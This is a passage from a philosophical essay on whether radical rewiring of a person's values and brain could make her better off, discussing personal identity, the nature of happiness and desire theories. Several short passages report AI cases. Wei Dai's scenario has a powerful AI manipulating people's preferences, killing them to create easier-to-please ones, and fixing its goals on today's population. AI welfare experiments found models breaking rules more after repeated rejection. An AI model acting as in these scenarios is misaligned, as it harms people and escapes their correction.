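Others would appeal to identity of character, meaning the values, traits or life story that make someone who she is. Hawkins accepts that almost any theory of this kind would count Chloe as a new self, but she worries that it might count Sharon as one too. A few years into treatment, Sharon would care very little about most of what once seemed important to her, so a philosopher who defines the self by its core values might say that she had become a new self. A philosopher who defines it by the story a person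 tells about herself might agree, because to enjoy her new life Sharon would have to abandon key parts of her old story, perhaps including the belief that she was deep and other people were shallow. These philosophers do not say exactly how much a self can change and still be the same self, and Hawkins will not rely on their theories to distinguish Sharon from Chloe until they do.

Hawkins also questions whether staying the same is good for people. Radical change is risky, which explains much of our caution but gives Chloe no reason to refuse a change whose results she knows. Something can have great value without its being a mistake to remove it from one's life, though people who value a thing tend to think it would be a mistake not to value it. Hawkins finds it mysterious why radical change would be bad in itself, and so bad that it is hardly ever worthwhile.

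Hawkins prefers to appeal to the difficulty of the transition. Someone whose personality has changed may need new friends, new projects and a new career, and may be very badly off until she finds them. The later life has to make up for this period and still be better than every alternative that involves less change. Sharon's later life can do so, because she is young and depression is already damaging her relationships. Chloe has more to lose, and Hawkins doubts that an alteration like hers would often be worthwhile in the real world. Simple hedonists would recommend it more often, because on their view a changed person could skip the slow work of making friends and look for easier pleasures. Hawkins counts this against simple hedonism.

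Transition costs would have to be very large to reverse Ana's case. If the later self got nothing in its early years and 9 a year after that, its total would fall below 240 only if the early period lasted more than 13 years. A surgeon able to rewire Ana's values could presumably also give her tastes that are easy to satisfy from the start. Chloe's scientist could do the same, and many people would probably still find his offer appalling, which suggests that they aren't reacting to transition costs. Hawkins admits that she hasn't entirely solved the problem, but she suggests that staying oneself matters when other goods depend on it, as some of the best ones usually do.

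McMahan's discount can give different results for Sharon and Chloe without drawing a line between an old self and a new one. Suppose Sharon can expect 3 units of wellbeing a year without the medication and 7 with it. She gains if *t* is above 3/7, or about 0.43, which is plausible for someone who keeps her memories and still appreciates art. If Chloe's figures are 6 and 9, she gains only if *t* is above 2/3, and wiping her mind would leave it far lower. Ana keeps her memories, as Sharon does, but like Chloe she has a good life to lose, and her rewiring goes deeper than Sharon's medication. The discount therefore probably counts against her accepting. Hawkins could fairly reply that the discount only describes our reluctance, without justifying it.

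### Whose interests count

The discount measures the stake Ana has before the operation. Once the later self exists, it has a strong interest in its own happiness, and a critic may ask why that interest shouldn't count. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (Chappell 2019) raises this question about the Cure. The patient will have a strong interest in the 60 years only if she accepts, and she will then have it for decades. Chappell thinks defenders of the discount should count only interests that will exist whichever choice she makes. In practice these are the interests she has up to the moment of choosing, and they favour refusal.

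Ben Bradley had objected to such a rule with the example of Mikey, who has no interest in trying a certain food but tries it because Jane says he will like it, and he does. If he had refused, he would never have wanted to eat the food, so the rule seems to imply that trying it did him no good. Chappell replies that Bradley confuses desires with interests. Mikey had an interest in pleasure all along, and the food gave him pleasure. He also has strong ties to the person who will be eating it a minute later. The reply works for Mikey but helps Ana less, because her ties to her later self are in doubt.

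Nils Holtug has criticised McMahan's account for relying on the principle that satisfying a future interest matters only if that interest comes to exist. He argues that this leaves out some satisfactions that seem to matter. Under this principle, either choice could seem right once Ana had made it. If she accepts, the later self's interests come to exist and count in favour of accepting. If she refuses, they never exist, so she has frustrated none of them. Chappell's rule avoids this awkward result by excluding the later self's interests.

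But it is hard to leave out all future interests. McKerlie discusses giving a fetus a drug that causes severe harm 20 years later. The fetus has almost no present stake in avoiding the harm, yet giving the drug is plainly wrong. McMahan explained that the future adult will have a strong interest in not suffering the harm. McKerlie replies that if future interests count as well as present ones, the account will usually give the same answers as the traditional view and keep little that is distinctive. For Ana, the later self's interest in its own life would count at full strength, and the answer would again be 360 against 240.

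Chappell's rule doesn't clearly solve this if Ana survives the rewiring. The adult will exist whether or not anyone gives the drug, and the later self seems different because it exists only if Ana accepts. But if Ana survives, she too will exist and have an interest in being happy whether or not she accepts. To exclude the later self's happiness, Chappell would have to explain why its interest in being happy is new and not the one Ana would have had anyway.

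McMahan now thinks that future interests can't explain every prenatal injury either. He imagines a child who develops spina bifida because her mother ignored medical advice. Because of the condition, she grows up to have a different partner, children and aims from those she would otherwise have had. She may reasonably prefer her actual life, though a life without spina bifida would have been better overall. McMahan says the injury was worse for her in the "life-comparative" sense, because her life as a whole is less good, but probably not in the "interest-based" sense, because it doesn't frustrate the interests she came to have. If Ana survives her rewiring, it could instead give her a better life as a whole but go against the interests she has when she chooses. McMahan gives more moral weight to interests, while Hawkins would look only at future welfare.

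Tim Campbell has argued that the discount leads to judgments that go round in a circle. His case involves two infants, Alex and Ben, and three options:

- X: Alex dies in infancy and Ben lives to 80.
- Y: Alex lives to 30 and Ben lives to 80.
- Z: Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies in infancy.

Suppose that in outcome X, Alex dies in infancy and Ben lives to 80. In Y, Alex dies at 30 and Ben still lives to 80. In Z, Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies in infancy. Y seems better than X, because Alex gains 30 years and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y, because at 30 Alex would have a strong interest in another 40 years, while the infant Ben has hardly any interest in his 80. But X seems better than Z, because if one of the two must die in infancy, it is better to save the one who will live longer. These judgments form a circle, and Campbell concluded that we should stop thinking a young adult's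 death is worse than a newborn's. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, accepts the circle and calls it innocuous. He thinks we should expect the weight of Alex's 30 years to vary with the alternative, because they are a gain compared with dying in infancy and a loss compared with living to 70.

Ana would face a related problem if the surgeons offered the rewiring in stages. Suppose each of ten operations replaces a different tenth of her original psychological links and raises her yearly wellbeing by 15 per cent. The selves before and after each operation share at least nine-tenths of their links. Since 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035, each operation looks like a small gain to the self about to have it. By the end her wellbeing is about 24 a year, but she has none of the links she started with. Judged from the beginning, she would do best to stop after the third operation,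 and having six or more would be worse than having none. But the self after the third operation has as much reason to accept the fourth as Ana had to accept the first. Anyone using the discount must therefore say whether they are judging one stage or the whole series, and from which self's position.

### Why pain may escape the discount

The discount seems much less plausible for suffering. McMahan accepts that the victim in Williams's torture case has reason to be afraid, but thinks he would have much weaker reason, if any, to look forward to benefits that came after the erasure. If that is right, the good and the suffering in Ana's later life should be discounted at different rates. Suppose the later self's 360 consists of 400 units of good and 40 of suffering, and only the good is discounted. Ana then gains only if 400*t* − 40 exceeds 240, which raises the break-even value of *t* from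 2/3 to 0.7.

McMahan draws a similar contrast for people deciding on behalf of others. He thinks there is more reason to give a living 60-year-old another 20 years than to ensure that a new person will live 20 years longer than someone else who could have been born instead. He is much less sure that the same is true of suffering. Preventing agony in an existing person seems only a little more urgent, if at all, than ensuring that whoever is born is someone who won't suffer it. An outsider judging Ana's case might therefore discount the later self's happiness as a benefit to Ana but count its pain almost in full, whether or not the later self is Ana.

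McKerlie objects that nobody has explained the asymmetry between future suffering and future happiness. The prospect of a life full of suffering seems a strong reason not to let a child be born, while the prospect of a happy life doesn't seem to make abortion wrong. But when a life would contain serious harms and greater goods, people let the goods outweigh the harms, so future goods appear to count in one choice and not in the other. McKerlie suspects that any good explanation will depend mainly on some idea other than time-relative interests.

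Williams's remark that pain depends very little on character suggests one such explanation. But the pleasure of a warm bath doesn't depend much on character either, so Ana could look forward to the later self's simplest pleasures without any discount. McMahan would probably disagree, because he imagines a creature that has intense pleasures but no memory, foresight or lasting desires, and finds almost no reason, for the creature's own sake now, to keep it alive. If he is wrong about such pleasures, Ana can count some of the 360 in full, but how much depends on what the later self is feeling when it rates a year at 9.

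## Whether the new mind's state is happiness

A rating of 9 is only a report, and the surgeons could produce it in several ways. They might make Ana's later life pleasant, give the later self some unfamiliar state that serves the function pleasure used to serve, or simply train it to answer "9" whenever anyone asks. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs an account of what makes a state happiness in a mind that isn't built like ours.

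### Lewis's madman and Martian

David Lewis considered the same problem for pain. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on. It turns his mind to mathematics, and when it is intense he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers, but he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who groans and pulls away from injuries as we do, but whose pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are really in pain.

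Functionalists define pain by its causal role: it is the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to lead to wincing, avoidance and complaint. This definition covers Lewis's Martian, in whom a different physical state plays that role, but leaves out his madman, whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Identity theorists say that pain is the physical state that plays the role in us. Philosophers usually use the firing of C-fibres as a stand-in for that state. This definition covers the madman, if his C-fibres are firing, but leaves out the Martian. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) explains that Lewis combined the two theories. On his account, the causal role determines which physical state is pain for a whole population, and an individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him.

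Happiness also has a causal role, though a looser one. Roughly, it is a state that arises when a creature thinks things are going well. It makes the creature want this to continue, expect more good things, take an interest in its surroundings and say that it is happy. Ana's later self would resemble the madman if the surgeons kept the brain circuits that carry human happiness and changed only what triggers them, and the Martian if they installed new circuits that play the same causal role. Lewis's theory allows for real happiness in both cases.

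The two tests can also conflict within a single brain. Suppose the old circuits are active all day but now only make the later self count ceiling tiles, while a new circuit does everything happiness used to do. On Lewis's theory, the population the later self belongs to determines which of the two is its happiness.

### Which population a rewired human belongs to

Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the population: it should be ours, since "pain" is our word; the individual should belong to it; the individual should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. He did not say how to weigh them, but Alward reads him as giving each about equal weight, so that the right population is the one that meets the most.

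If we count this way for Ana, with humanity and "minds rewired like hers" as the candidates, the result depends on what the surgery has turned her into.

| After the rewiring, Ana is | Humanity meets | The rewired minds meet | Standard for her happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still human | Three: ours, she belongs, natural kind | Two: she belongs, she is typical | The human brain state |
| A member of a new natural kind | Two: ours, natural kind | Three: she belongs, she is typical, natural kind | The state that plays the role in the new kind |
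| No longer human, and not in any natural kind | Two: ours, natural kind | Two: she belongs, she is typical | A tie |

Alward found a similar tie in Lewis's own example of a mad Martian and argued that changing how much each criterion counts doesn't help. Being typical has to count for more than being one of us if a robot is to be judged by other robots of its design, which are not a natural kind. The reverse has to hold if the human madman is to be judged by humanity rather than by a wider group of animals in which his state is normal. Alward concluded that the theory may be beyond repair. Its defenders can answer that a tie is sometimes the right result, because there may be no fact about whether certain odd creatures are in pain.

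Lewis would probably have judged Ana by reference to other humans as long as she remained human. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) asked how to work out an individual's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. He said that it is wrong to look at a human alone, because there are others of his kind, though this would be right for a unique being. On this view, the new circuit in the tile-counting case is not Ana's happiness, however well it plays the role of happiness in her.

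But her happiness then depends on other people's brains. If an AI system later rewired most of humanity in the same way, the new circuit would become the state that plays the role of happiness in humans, and Ana would become happy without any change in her. Elliott's undated draft *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a further difficulty. We could define an artificial state that is ordinary pleasure in everyone except Ana, and in Ana is whatever her brain is doing. Because one person makes no measurable difference to what is typical of billions, that state fits the typical human role almost perfectly, and by Lewis's definition she could count as being in pleasure, or equally in pain. Elliott doesn't reject functionalism on these grounds, but he thinks its supporters have to refine it, perhaps by excluding such artificial states.

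The population rule seems the weakest part of Lewis's theory for judging Ana's case. Ana wants to know what her years will be like, and that can't depend on how many of her neighbours had the same surgery. But his two tests are still useful as evidence without the rule. If the later self's state plays the role of happiness and also uses the circuits that play this role in humans, there is little room for doubt that it is happiness. If it passes only one test, there is more room for doubt, and if it passes neither, the 9 is not evidence that the later self is happy.

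### Whether the tests leave out the feeling

An obvious objection is that neither test mentions how the state feels. Lewis thought this objection was confused. He wrote that pain is a feeling, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. Anyone who agrees that causal role and physical make-up determine whether a state is pain has no reason to deny that they determine whether it hurts.

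Lewis's opponents say that someone could know every physical and functional fact about an experience and still not know what it is like. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis replied with the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lessons in physiology won't teach you what it tastes like, but Lewis held that tasting it gives you the abilities to recognise and imagine the taste, not further information. He compared us to a device that can store descriptions of patterns but can recognise a pattern only after it has encountered an example and made a template, so that before then it lacks an ability but no facts.

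If Lewis is right, Ana's inability to imagine the later self's happiness doesn't count against its being happiness. She has no experience to imagine it from, just as she would have none for a food she had never tried. If his opponents are right, examining the later self's brain and behaviour could not reveal everything about its state, and even a complete record of the operation would leave the judge unsure. The dispute is still open. It matters more for Ana than for ordinary people because we normally assume that others feel much as we do, and in her case the surgeons have removed the grounds for that assumption.

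### Wanting, liking and approving

"Happy" can refer to at least five things that usually occur together in humans. A *reward*, in the engineer's sense, is a signal that makes whatever preceded it more likely to happen again. *Wanting* is being drawn towards something. *Liking* is the brain's positive reaction to getting it. *Felt pleasure* is what people ordinarily mean by "happy", and *Can they Feel?* describes it as a subjective feeling of niceness. *Approval* is a judgment that one's life is going well, which a person can make without much pleasure, as when a mountaineer approves of a year in which she was mostly cold and frightened.

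Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that wanting and liking can occur separately. According to *On the physiology of jouissance*, they measured wanting in rats by the effort an animal will make to get a reward, and liking by facial reactions to taste. Sweet and bitter tastes produce distinct expressions, many of which rodents share with human infants and other primates. Interfering with dopamine, long considered the brain's pleasure chemical, did not change the rats' positive reactions to sugar. In humans, raising dopamine is not enough to produce pleasure.

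Liking depends on much smaller brain structures than wanting does. Experimenters have found several "hedonic hotspots", where a local injection of the right drug strengthens the liking reaction to sweetness. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists sites in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, among others. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the liking circuit as small and fragile and the wanting system as large and robust. He suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

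Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means something more primitive than an ordinary desire. It needs no conscious goal, and the person need not enjoy what they "want". In the theory of addiction he developed with Terry Robinson, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to drugs and cues for them, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without liking it any better. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies the same distinction to gamblers.

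The later self might therefore pursue its new activities with great energy, resist any attempt to reverse the operation and still get very little pleasure. Because the wanting system is much larger than the liking system, surgeons who tried to produce happiness by trial and error might increase wanting first. Strong liking reactions would be better evidence of pleasure, but even in rats, experimenters observe only the face and the brain and have to infer the feeling.

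### Heath's patients

The best-known human cases come from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University found that a rat would keep returning to the spot in its enclosure where certain parts of its brain had been stimulated, and would press a lever for more stimulation. In the same decade, Heath began implanting electrodes in patients with schizophrenia, on the theory that it was a disorder of emotion. He concentrated on what he called the septal region, near the front of the brain's midline.

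*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment that his group published in 1963. They implanted electrodes in eight structures in the brain of a 35-year-old man and labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive". The man had a lever and a button that each activated one electrode, and the researchers varied the connections and the current to see how his behaviour changed.

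The patients' own remarks are more informative than their rates of pressing. In another 1963 article, "Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man", Heath reported that a man with narcolepsy said septal stimulation felt "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. The man explained that he pressed the button, sometimes frantically, to try to reach the orgasm, but he never could, and this sometimes frustrated him. A second patient, who had epilepsy, pressed one button more than any other, although it made him irritable and was not the one he found most pleasant. He felt that he was about to recover a memory and kept pressing to bring it into focus.

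In 1972 Charles Moan and Heath described a patient known as B-19, whose septal region they stimulated in an attempt to make a gay man heterosexual. When he was given a button that delivered the stimulation, he pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when they took it away. Moan and Heath reported that he felt euphoria, but a sceptic could explain the pressing and the protests by wanting alone.

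According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, researchers still disagree about whether septal stimulation produces pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation. Heath's "septal region" included several neighbouring structures, among them part of the ventral striatum, so his reports can't show which tissue produced the effects. He wrote in 1964 that stimulation there had caused some degree of sexual arousal in 54 patients, though never orgasm. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, his patients reported pleasure but improved little, and infections and seizures were common early on because his team had little experience implanting electrodes.

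The records should also be read with caution because the patients were seriously ill and dependent on the doctors questioning them, and those doctors had decided in advance which electrodes ought to feel good. The records are good evidence that stimulating a human brain can produce something the person will work hard to repeat, and fair evidence that some of it felt pleasant. They provide very little evidence about what living with such stimulation for years would be like, since the sessions lasted only hours.

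Some people nonetheless support wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure by acting directly on the brain rather than through anything the person does or has. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) claims that bliss from electrodes doesn't seem to fade with use, but Heath's records don't contain strong enough evidence to support that. Gómez-Emilsson also warns that the energetic euphoria that stimulants produce strengthens whatever the person is doing at the time, and can crowd out every other interest. A later self with one overwhelming interest might rate its years at 9 for this reason.

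### A satisfied goal and a pleased mind

A reward signal or a met goal is not enough for pleasure. If a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips had just made a million, most people would not say it was happy. For anyone who thinks it is happy because it got what it was built to seek, a simpler case is an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain". Flicking the switch to "pleasure" does no one any good. A later self that rated its years by how many of its goals it had met might therefore feel nothing at all.

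A functionalist can agree that the switch is not happy. Its position has a label but hardly any causal role. It does not draw the switch's attention, compete with other concerns, affect its expectations or lead it to look for more. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a related test that Daniel Dennett proposed for beliefs and desires. We should credit a thing with them only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mere physical object or artefact would. Thinking of a switch as pleased does not explain its behaviour any better.

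The paperclip maker is harder to dismiss because, on many theories, it really wants paperclips if it plans, learns from setbacks and changes its methods when steel runs short. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that existing AI agents would have desires on most theories of desire, and that much simpler learning systems would have beliefs on some theories. On a stricter, hedonic theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a machine incapable of feeling would have no desires.

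Even a machine with real desires might satisfy them without pleasure, as people do when they keep a promise to someone who has died. A functionalist has to say what more pleasure requires. The likely answer is a general state that rises and falls with how things are going and affects the machine's attention, effort and later choices well beyond paperclips. A functionalist would have to call a machine with such a state pleased, while a critic would say it was only a more complicated switch. They would then have no example left that both accept, which is the same disagreement as in the Vegemite case.

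Dennett (1978) reported Keith Gunderson's observation that getting a machine to feel is a very different task from getting it to think, and may take new hardware as well as cleverer programs. Dennett thought this only partly explained the difficulty. If Gunderson is even partly right, Ana's later self is more likely to have feelings than the paperclip maker, because it still runs on a human brain.

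### How researchers look for such states in AI systems

Researchers who study AI welfare face a harder version of the judge's problem, because a language model doesn't share our brain structure or evolutionary history. It has also learned from human writing how a happy person talks, so it could talk that way without being happy.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose. They asked models made by Anthropic what they would most like to discuss, then let each model move through a virtual space of four rooms, which held letters about its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Later they attached costs and rewards to the rooms. Stated preferences matched actual choices fairly well, though better in some models and conditions than in others. They also gave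 models a questionnaire about purpose, autonomy and similar matters, but the answers generally changed when the prompt was altered in ways that kept its meaning. They said they were uncertain whether they had measured welfare.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defines functional welfare as welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. The paper proposes three tests: several measures should agree; the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it; and a model trained to have a different level of functional welfare should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. In experiments on Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers increased several signs of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. Further training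 reduced both.

A judge could borrow these tests for Ana. The later self's ratings should agree with its choices and its brain activity. Its happiness should show up in situations the surgeons didn't plan for. After the same bad week, it should differ from an unaltered person in more than its answers to questions. Passing would be good evidence that a single state lies behind the 9, and that the surgeons didn't just train a reply. It would not show that the state feels good. Jhaveri and colleagues make their claims "whatever their moral status", and Tagliabue and Dung assume for the sake of argument that the models can have welfare. Failing would be weaker evidence than passing, because a strange mind may have states that it can't put into terms we understand.

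### Whether real happiness would be enough

A later self could pass every test for happiness and still seem unfortunate. Nagel's contented patient would pass because his circuits and pleasures are human, yet he seems unfortunate. Nagel noticed that an actual three-month-old baby in the same condition doesn't seem unfortunate.

A hedonist could reply that the man's old life might have held more pleasure than a custodian can supply, so the hedonist can pity him too, for the pleasure he has lost. We can exclude this possibility by giving him Ana's numbers, 6 a year before the injury and 9 a year after it. A consistent hedonist must then call the injury fortunate. Anyone who still thinks it a misfortune believes that wellbeing includes something besides pleasure. Robert Nozick drew the same conclusion from his experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they liked.

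One explanation, from perfectionism, is that what is good for a being depends on its kind. Babies do well on milk and sleep, but adults need understanding, friendship and some control over their own affairs.

This view has a problem with individuals that depart from their kind. McMahan imagined a chimpanzee that gene therapy has given mental powers far beyond those of its species. If it later lost them and became an ordinary chimpanzee, it would be doing perfectly well by the standard of its kind, but it would seem to have suffered a misfortune much like that of Nagel's patient. The powers it had, and could have kept, appear to matter more than its species. If so, the judge should compare the later self's life with the one Ana would otherwise have led, even if the later self now belongs to some other kind.

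A manipulator could also exploit a standard that judges Ana's wellbeing by the kind of being she is. He could make her count as flourishing by turning her into a creature that needs very little, just as he could rewrite her desires so that they were easy to satisfy. Anyone judging her wellbeing must also be consistent about what she has become. An animalist, who thinks Ana survives as the same human animal, can hardly excuse the loss of her friendships on the ground that she is no longer human. Someone who thinks she is an embodied mind can more easily say that she survives as another kind of being, with its own needs.

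### The questions in order

Someone judging whether Ana's 9 is happiness, and whether the happiness is enough, could ask the following.

1. What is the later self reporting: a reward signal, a satisfied want, felt pleasure, or approval of its life?
2. Does the state behind the report do the work of happiness, including in situations that nobody designed?
3. Are the human circuits for liking still involved? If they are not, only the causal role supports the claim that the state is happiness.
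4. Is there reason to think the later self feels the state? A judge who accepts Lewis's argument has already answered this, while one who rejects it should leave some doubt.
5. If the happiness is real, what did Ana lose to get it, compared with the life she would otherwise have had?
6. If the judge excuses the loss because the later self is a different kind of being, did the surgeons choose that kind because it is easy to please?

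## Whether to judge by the values held before or after the change

A surgeon who wants Ana to be satisfied can change her life to suit her values, or make her values fit the life she has. *The Desire Machine* imagines an extreme version of the second method, in which minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. She still lives in the real world and nothing frustrates her, but she never wants things to be different, so she stops trying to change them and becomes apathetic.

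The desire machine causes the same trouble for desire theories that Nozick's experience machine causes for hedonism. A desire theorist can say that people in Nozick's machine are badly off because they enjoy themselves without getting what they want. But people who come out of the desire machine get everything they want and enjoy it, so desire theorists and hedonists would both have to recommend the operation. Most people would think they were wrong.

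Desire theorists can judge a change in a person's desires only by the desires she had before it or the ones she has afterwards, and both choices lead to difficulties. If they use her earlier desires, almost every change is a mistake, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to get it. This implies that adults should have kept the ambitions they had at five. If they use her later desires, she should acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, wanting something she already has would be better still, and wanting whatever happens would be best.

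Many desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life, so they could say she gains nothing from wanting distant wars to continue. But the machine also makes her want her dull job and bad back, and those desires are about her life.

*The Desire Machine* proposes that desires, like beliefs and fears, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear fits what is dangerous, belief fits what is true, and desire fits what is worth wanting. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to wellbeing. Someone who has used the machine has many satisfied desires, but they include desires for injustice and for her own stagnation, so her wellbeing is lower than before. This proposal gives up a purely subjective theory, since a person's desires alone no longer determine how well off she is. But what is fitting can still depend on who has the desire, as dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to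 want but not for its owner.

That last point makes the remedy less decisive for Ana. Suppose her yearly scores measure satisfied desires, and the desires in her unaltered life are fully fitting. The later self's 9 is then better than her 6 only if the later self's desires are, on average, more than two-thirds as fitting as those in the unaltered life. They may be fully fitting if the rewiring has made her a new kind of creature, as sweepings are fitting for Aristotle's donkey, but they may not be if she is still human.

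### Arneson's pill and the easier way to satisfy people

Richard Arneson (2006) imagined a similar change without the apathy. In his example, he is married to Sam, has close family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly replace these attachments with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would have more satisfied desires over his lifetime. The new desires could be more appealing. If the pill made him want only to read about science, he would do so happily for the rest of his life, with no illusions about what he had given up, but he would still have left Sam. John Rawls complained in 1982 that views of this kind treat us as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty if doing so promises more satisfaction.

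A defender of the pill could say that Arneson is neglecting his future satisfaction, like a young man who refuses to save for old age. But the young man will want money when he is old whether or not he saves, while Arneson will have the new desires only if he takes the pill. They are induced preferences, meaning they exist only because of the intervention being judged. If he refuses, nobody goes without anything they want. Some philosophers conclude that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have but no reason to create preferences in order to satisfy them. Chappell's rule about interests gives the same result when applied to preferences.

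This view must allow for learning. A child who comes to love music through lessons gains a new preference, and it seems to benefit her. Defenders can reply that she was already disposed to enjoy music and the lessons only developed that disposition. Ana's surgeons could say the same only if they had removed an obstacle to something she was already disposed to enjoy, but by stipulation they changed the dispositions themselves.

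In 2007 a member of a utilitarian internet forum asked whether, if the aim is to make people's preferences and the world match, it would be much easier to change the preferences. Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, showed how hard it is to rule out that approach. A powerful AI system that tried to satisfy everyone who ever exists might persuade people to like the world as it is, or kill them and create others who are easier to please. If it counted only people alive at the time of each decision, it would lose that incentive, but its goal would shift as people were born and died. It would then have reason to fix its goal permanently on the people alive now, so that the wishes of whoever happened to be alive on one date would govern the whole future.

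Ana's choice raises the same problem within one life. If the values she will have after the operation count, the surgeons can get the verdict they want by changing those values. If only her current values count, what is good for her over the next 40 years depends on them, however much she changes.

### Four scores for one year

So far each self has scored only its own life. To test the possible standards, a judge also needs each self's score for the other's life. Suppose they score one year as follows.

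| | Unaltered life | Rewired life |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self's score | 6 | 2 |
| Later self's score | 3 | 9 |

Ana should refuse if we judge by her earlier self's values. These are the only values she has to choose with, and sometimes they clearly should prevail. *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* gives the example of someone who will rewire your brain tonight so that you are bent on mass murder. You wouldn't buy knives this afternoon to help your future self. But this example supports Ana's refusal less than it seems to, because much of our reaction comes from concern for the victims, and Ana's later self need not harm anyone.

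Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man whose present values plainly shouldn't prevail. If Erik pays an extra £50 this month, his pension scheme will give him a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is 90. He would love the trip now but probably won't at 90. By then, the person who would have enjoyed it will no longer exist in the relevant sense.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) draws a distinction that helps to explain the difference. Some desires are conditional on the person still having them. Erik wants thrills only for as long as he would enjoy them. But someone who wants to be honest in later life wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then. Ana could sort her objections in the same way. If she gives the rewired life a 2 because it contains no concerts, and her later self won't miss them, she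 is making Erik's mistake and should raise the score. She has no such reason to raise it if her objection is that she would no longer care what happened to her friends.

Judging by present values doesn't rule out every change either. Pettigrew also describes Giang, who values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If Ana had a similar wish, her own values would favour some rewiring.

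### The later self's values, and the values of each moment

Ana should accept if we judge by her later self's values. People often reason this way about having children, since parents tend to be glad they did. But later approval is weak evidence when the choice itself produced it. Everyone who used the desire machine, for example, would fully approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew takes up a worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because her values changed.

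It is also unclear which later self Ana should consult. If she refuses, the later Ana will be unaltered and presumably glad that she refused. Bykvist describes a similar case, in which a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. If the better life is the one he prefers once he is living it, then whichever he chooses will be better. He can't use that standard to decide, because he would have to know what he will do before he could find out what he should do. Pettigrew's example of Cheragh is more awkward, because she will regret either choice. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, by which the novel would have been good, and wish she had written it.

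A judge could instead score each year by the values of whoever is living it. The unaltered year then gets 6 and the rewired year 9, so Ana should accept. The original comparison between 240 and 360 worked this way, so it already favoured one answer to the question of whose values count.

Counting desires at the moment people have them has odd results. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined someone who offers to make you an addict. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection that was neither pleasant nor painful, and you would always have a supply. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, this would make your life better. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) examines the objection that desire theories misjudge the effects of fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in strength, and finds that the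 simplest moment-by-moment theory fails to capture our intuitions. Giving extra weight to long-held values would favour Ana's at first, but this would only delay the conflict, because the later self will eventually have held its values for 40 years.

### Values that both selves share

Ana and the later self disagree about the two lives as wholes, but they may still share some values. Neither wants toothache, for instance, and both may like understanding how things work. To be fair to both selves, a judge could compare the lives on these points alone. But the surgeons control how much the two selves have in common. If the only taste that survived was a liking for warm baths, the judge would have to assess Ana's welfare solely by how well each life satisfied that liking.

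Bykvist shows that even complete agreement between two selves may not settle which life is better. He imagines someone with two possible lives. In the first, she would score the first life 0 and the second −2. In the second, she would score the first life 8 and the second 6. She would prefer the first life whichever one she led, but she would be indifferent to it while living it and would be glad to be living the second. We therefore contradict ourselves if we say both that a life is good for her when she favours it while living it and that one life is better for her than another when she would prefer it in both. With three lives, following whichever preference two selves share can produce a circle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first.

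### What a better-informed Ana would want

Perhaps the judge should ask what Ana would want if she understood everything relevant, and ignore what either self actually values. Peter Railton (1986) proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. This informed self acts as an adviser. If she knew all of medicine, she might not need a doctor herself, but she would still want her uninformed self to see one.

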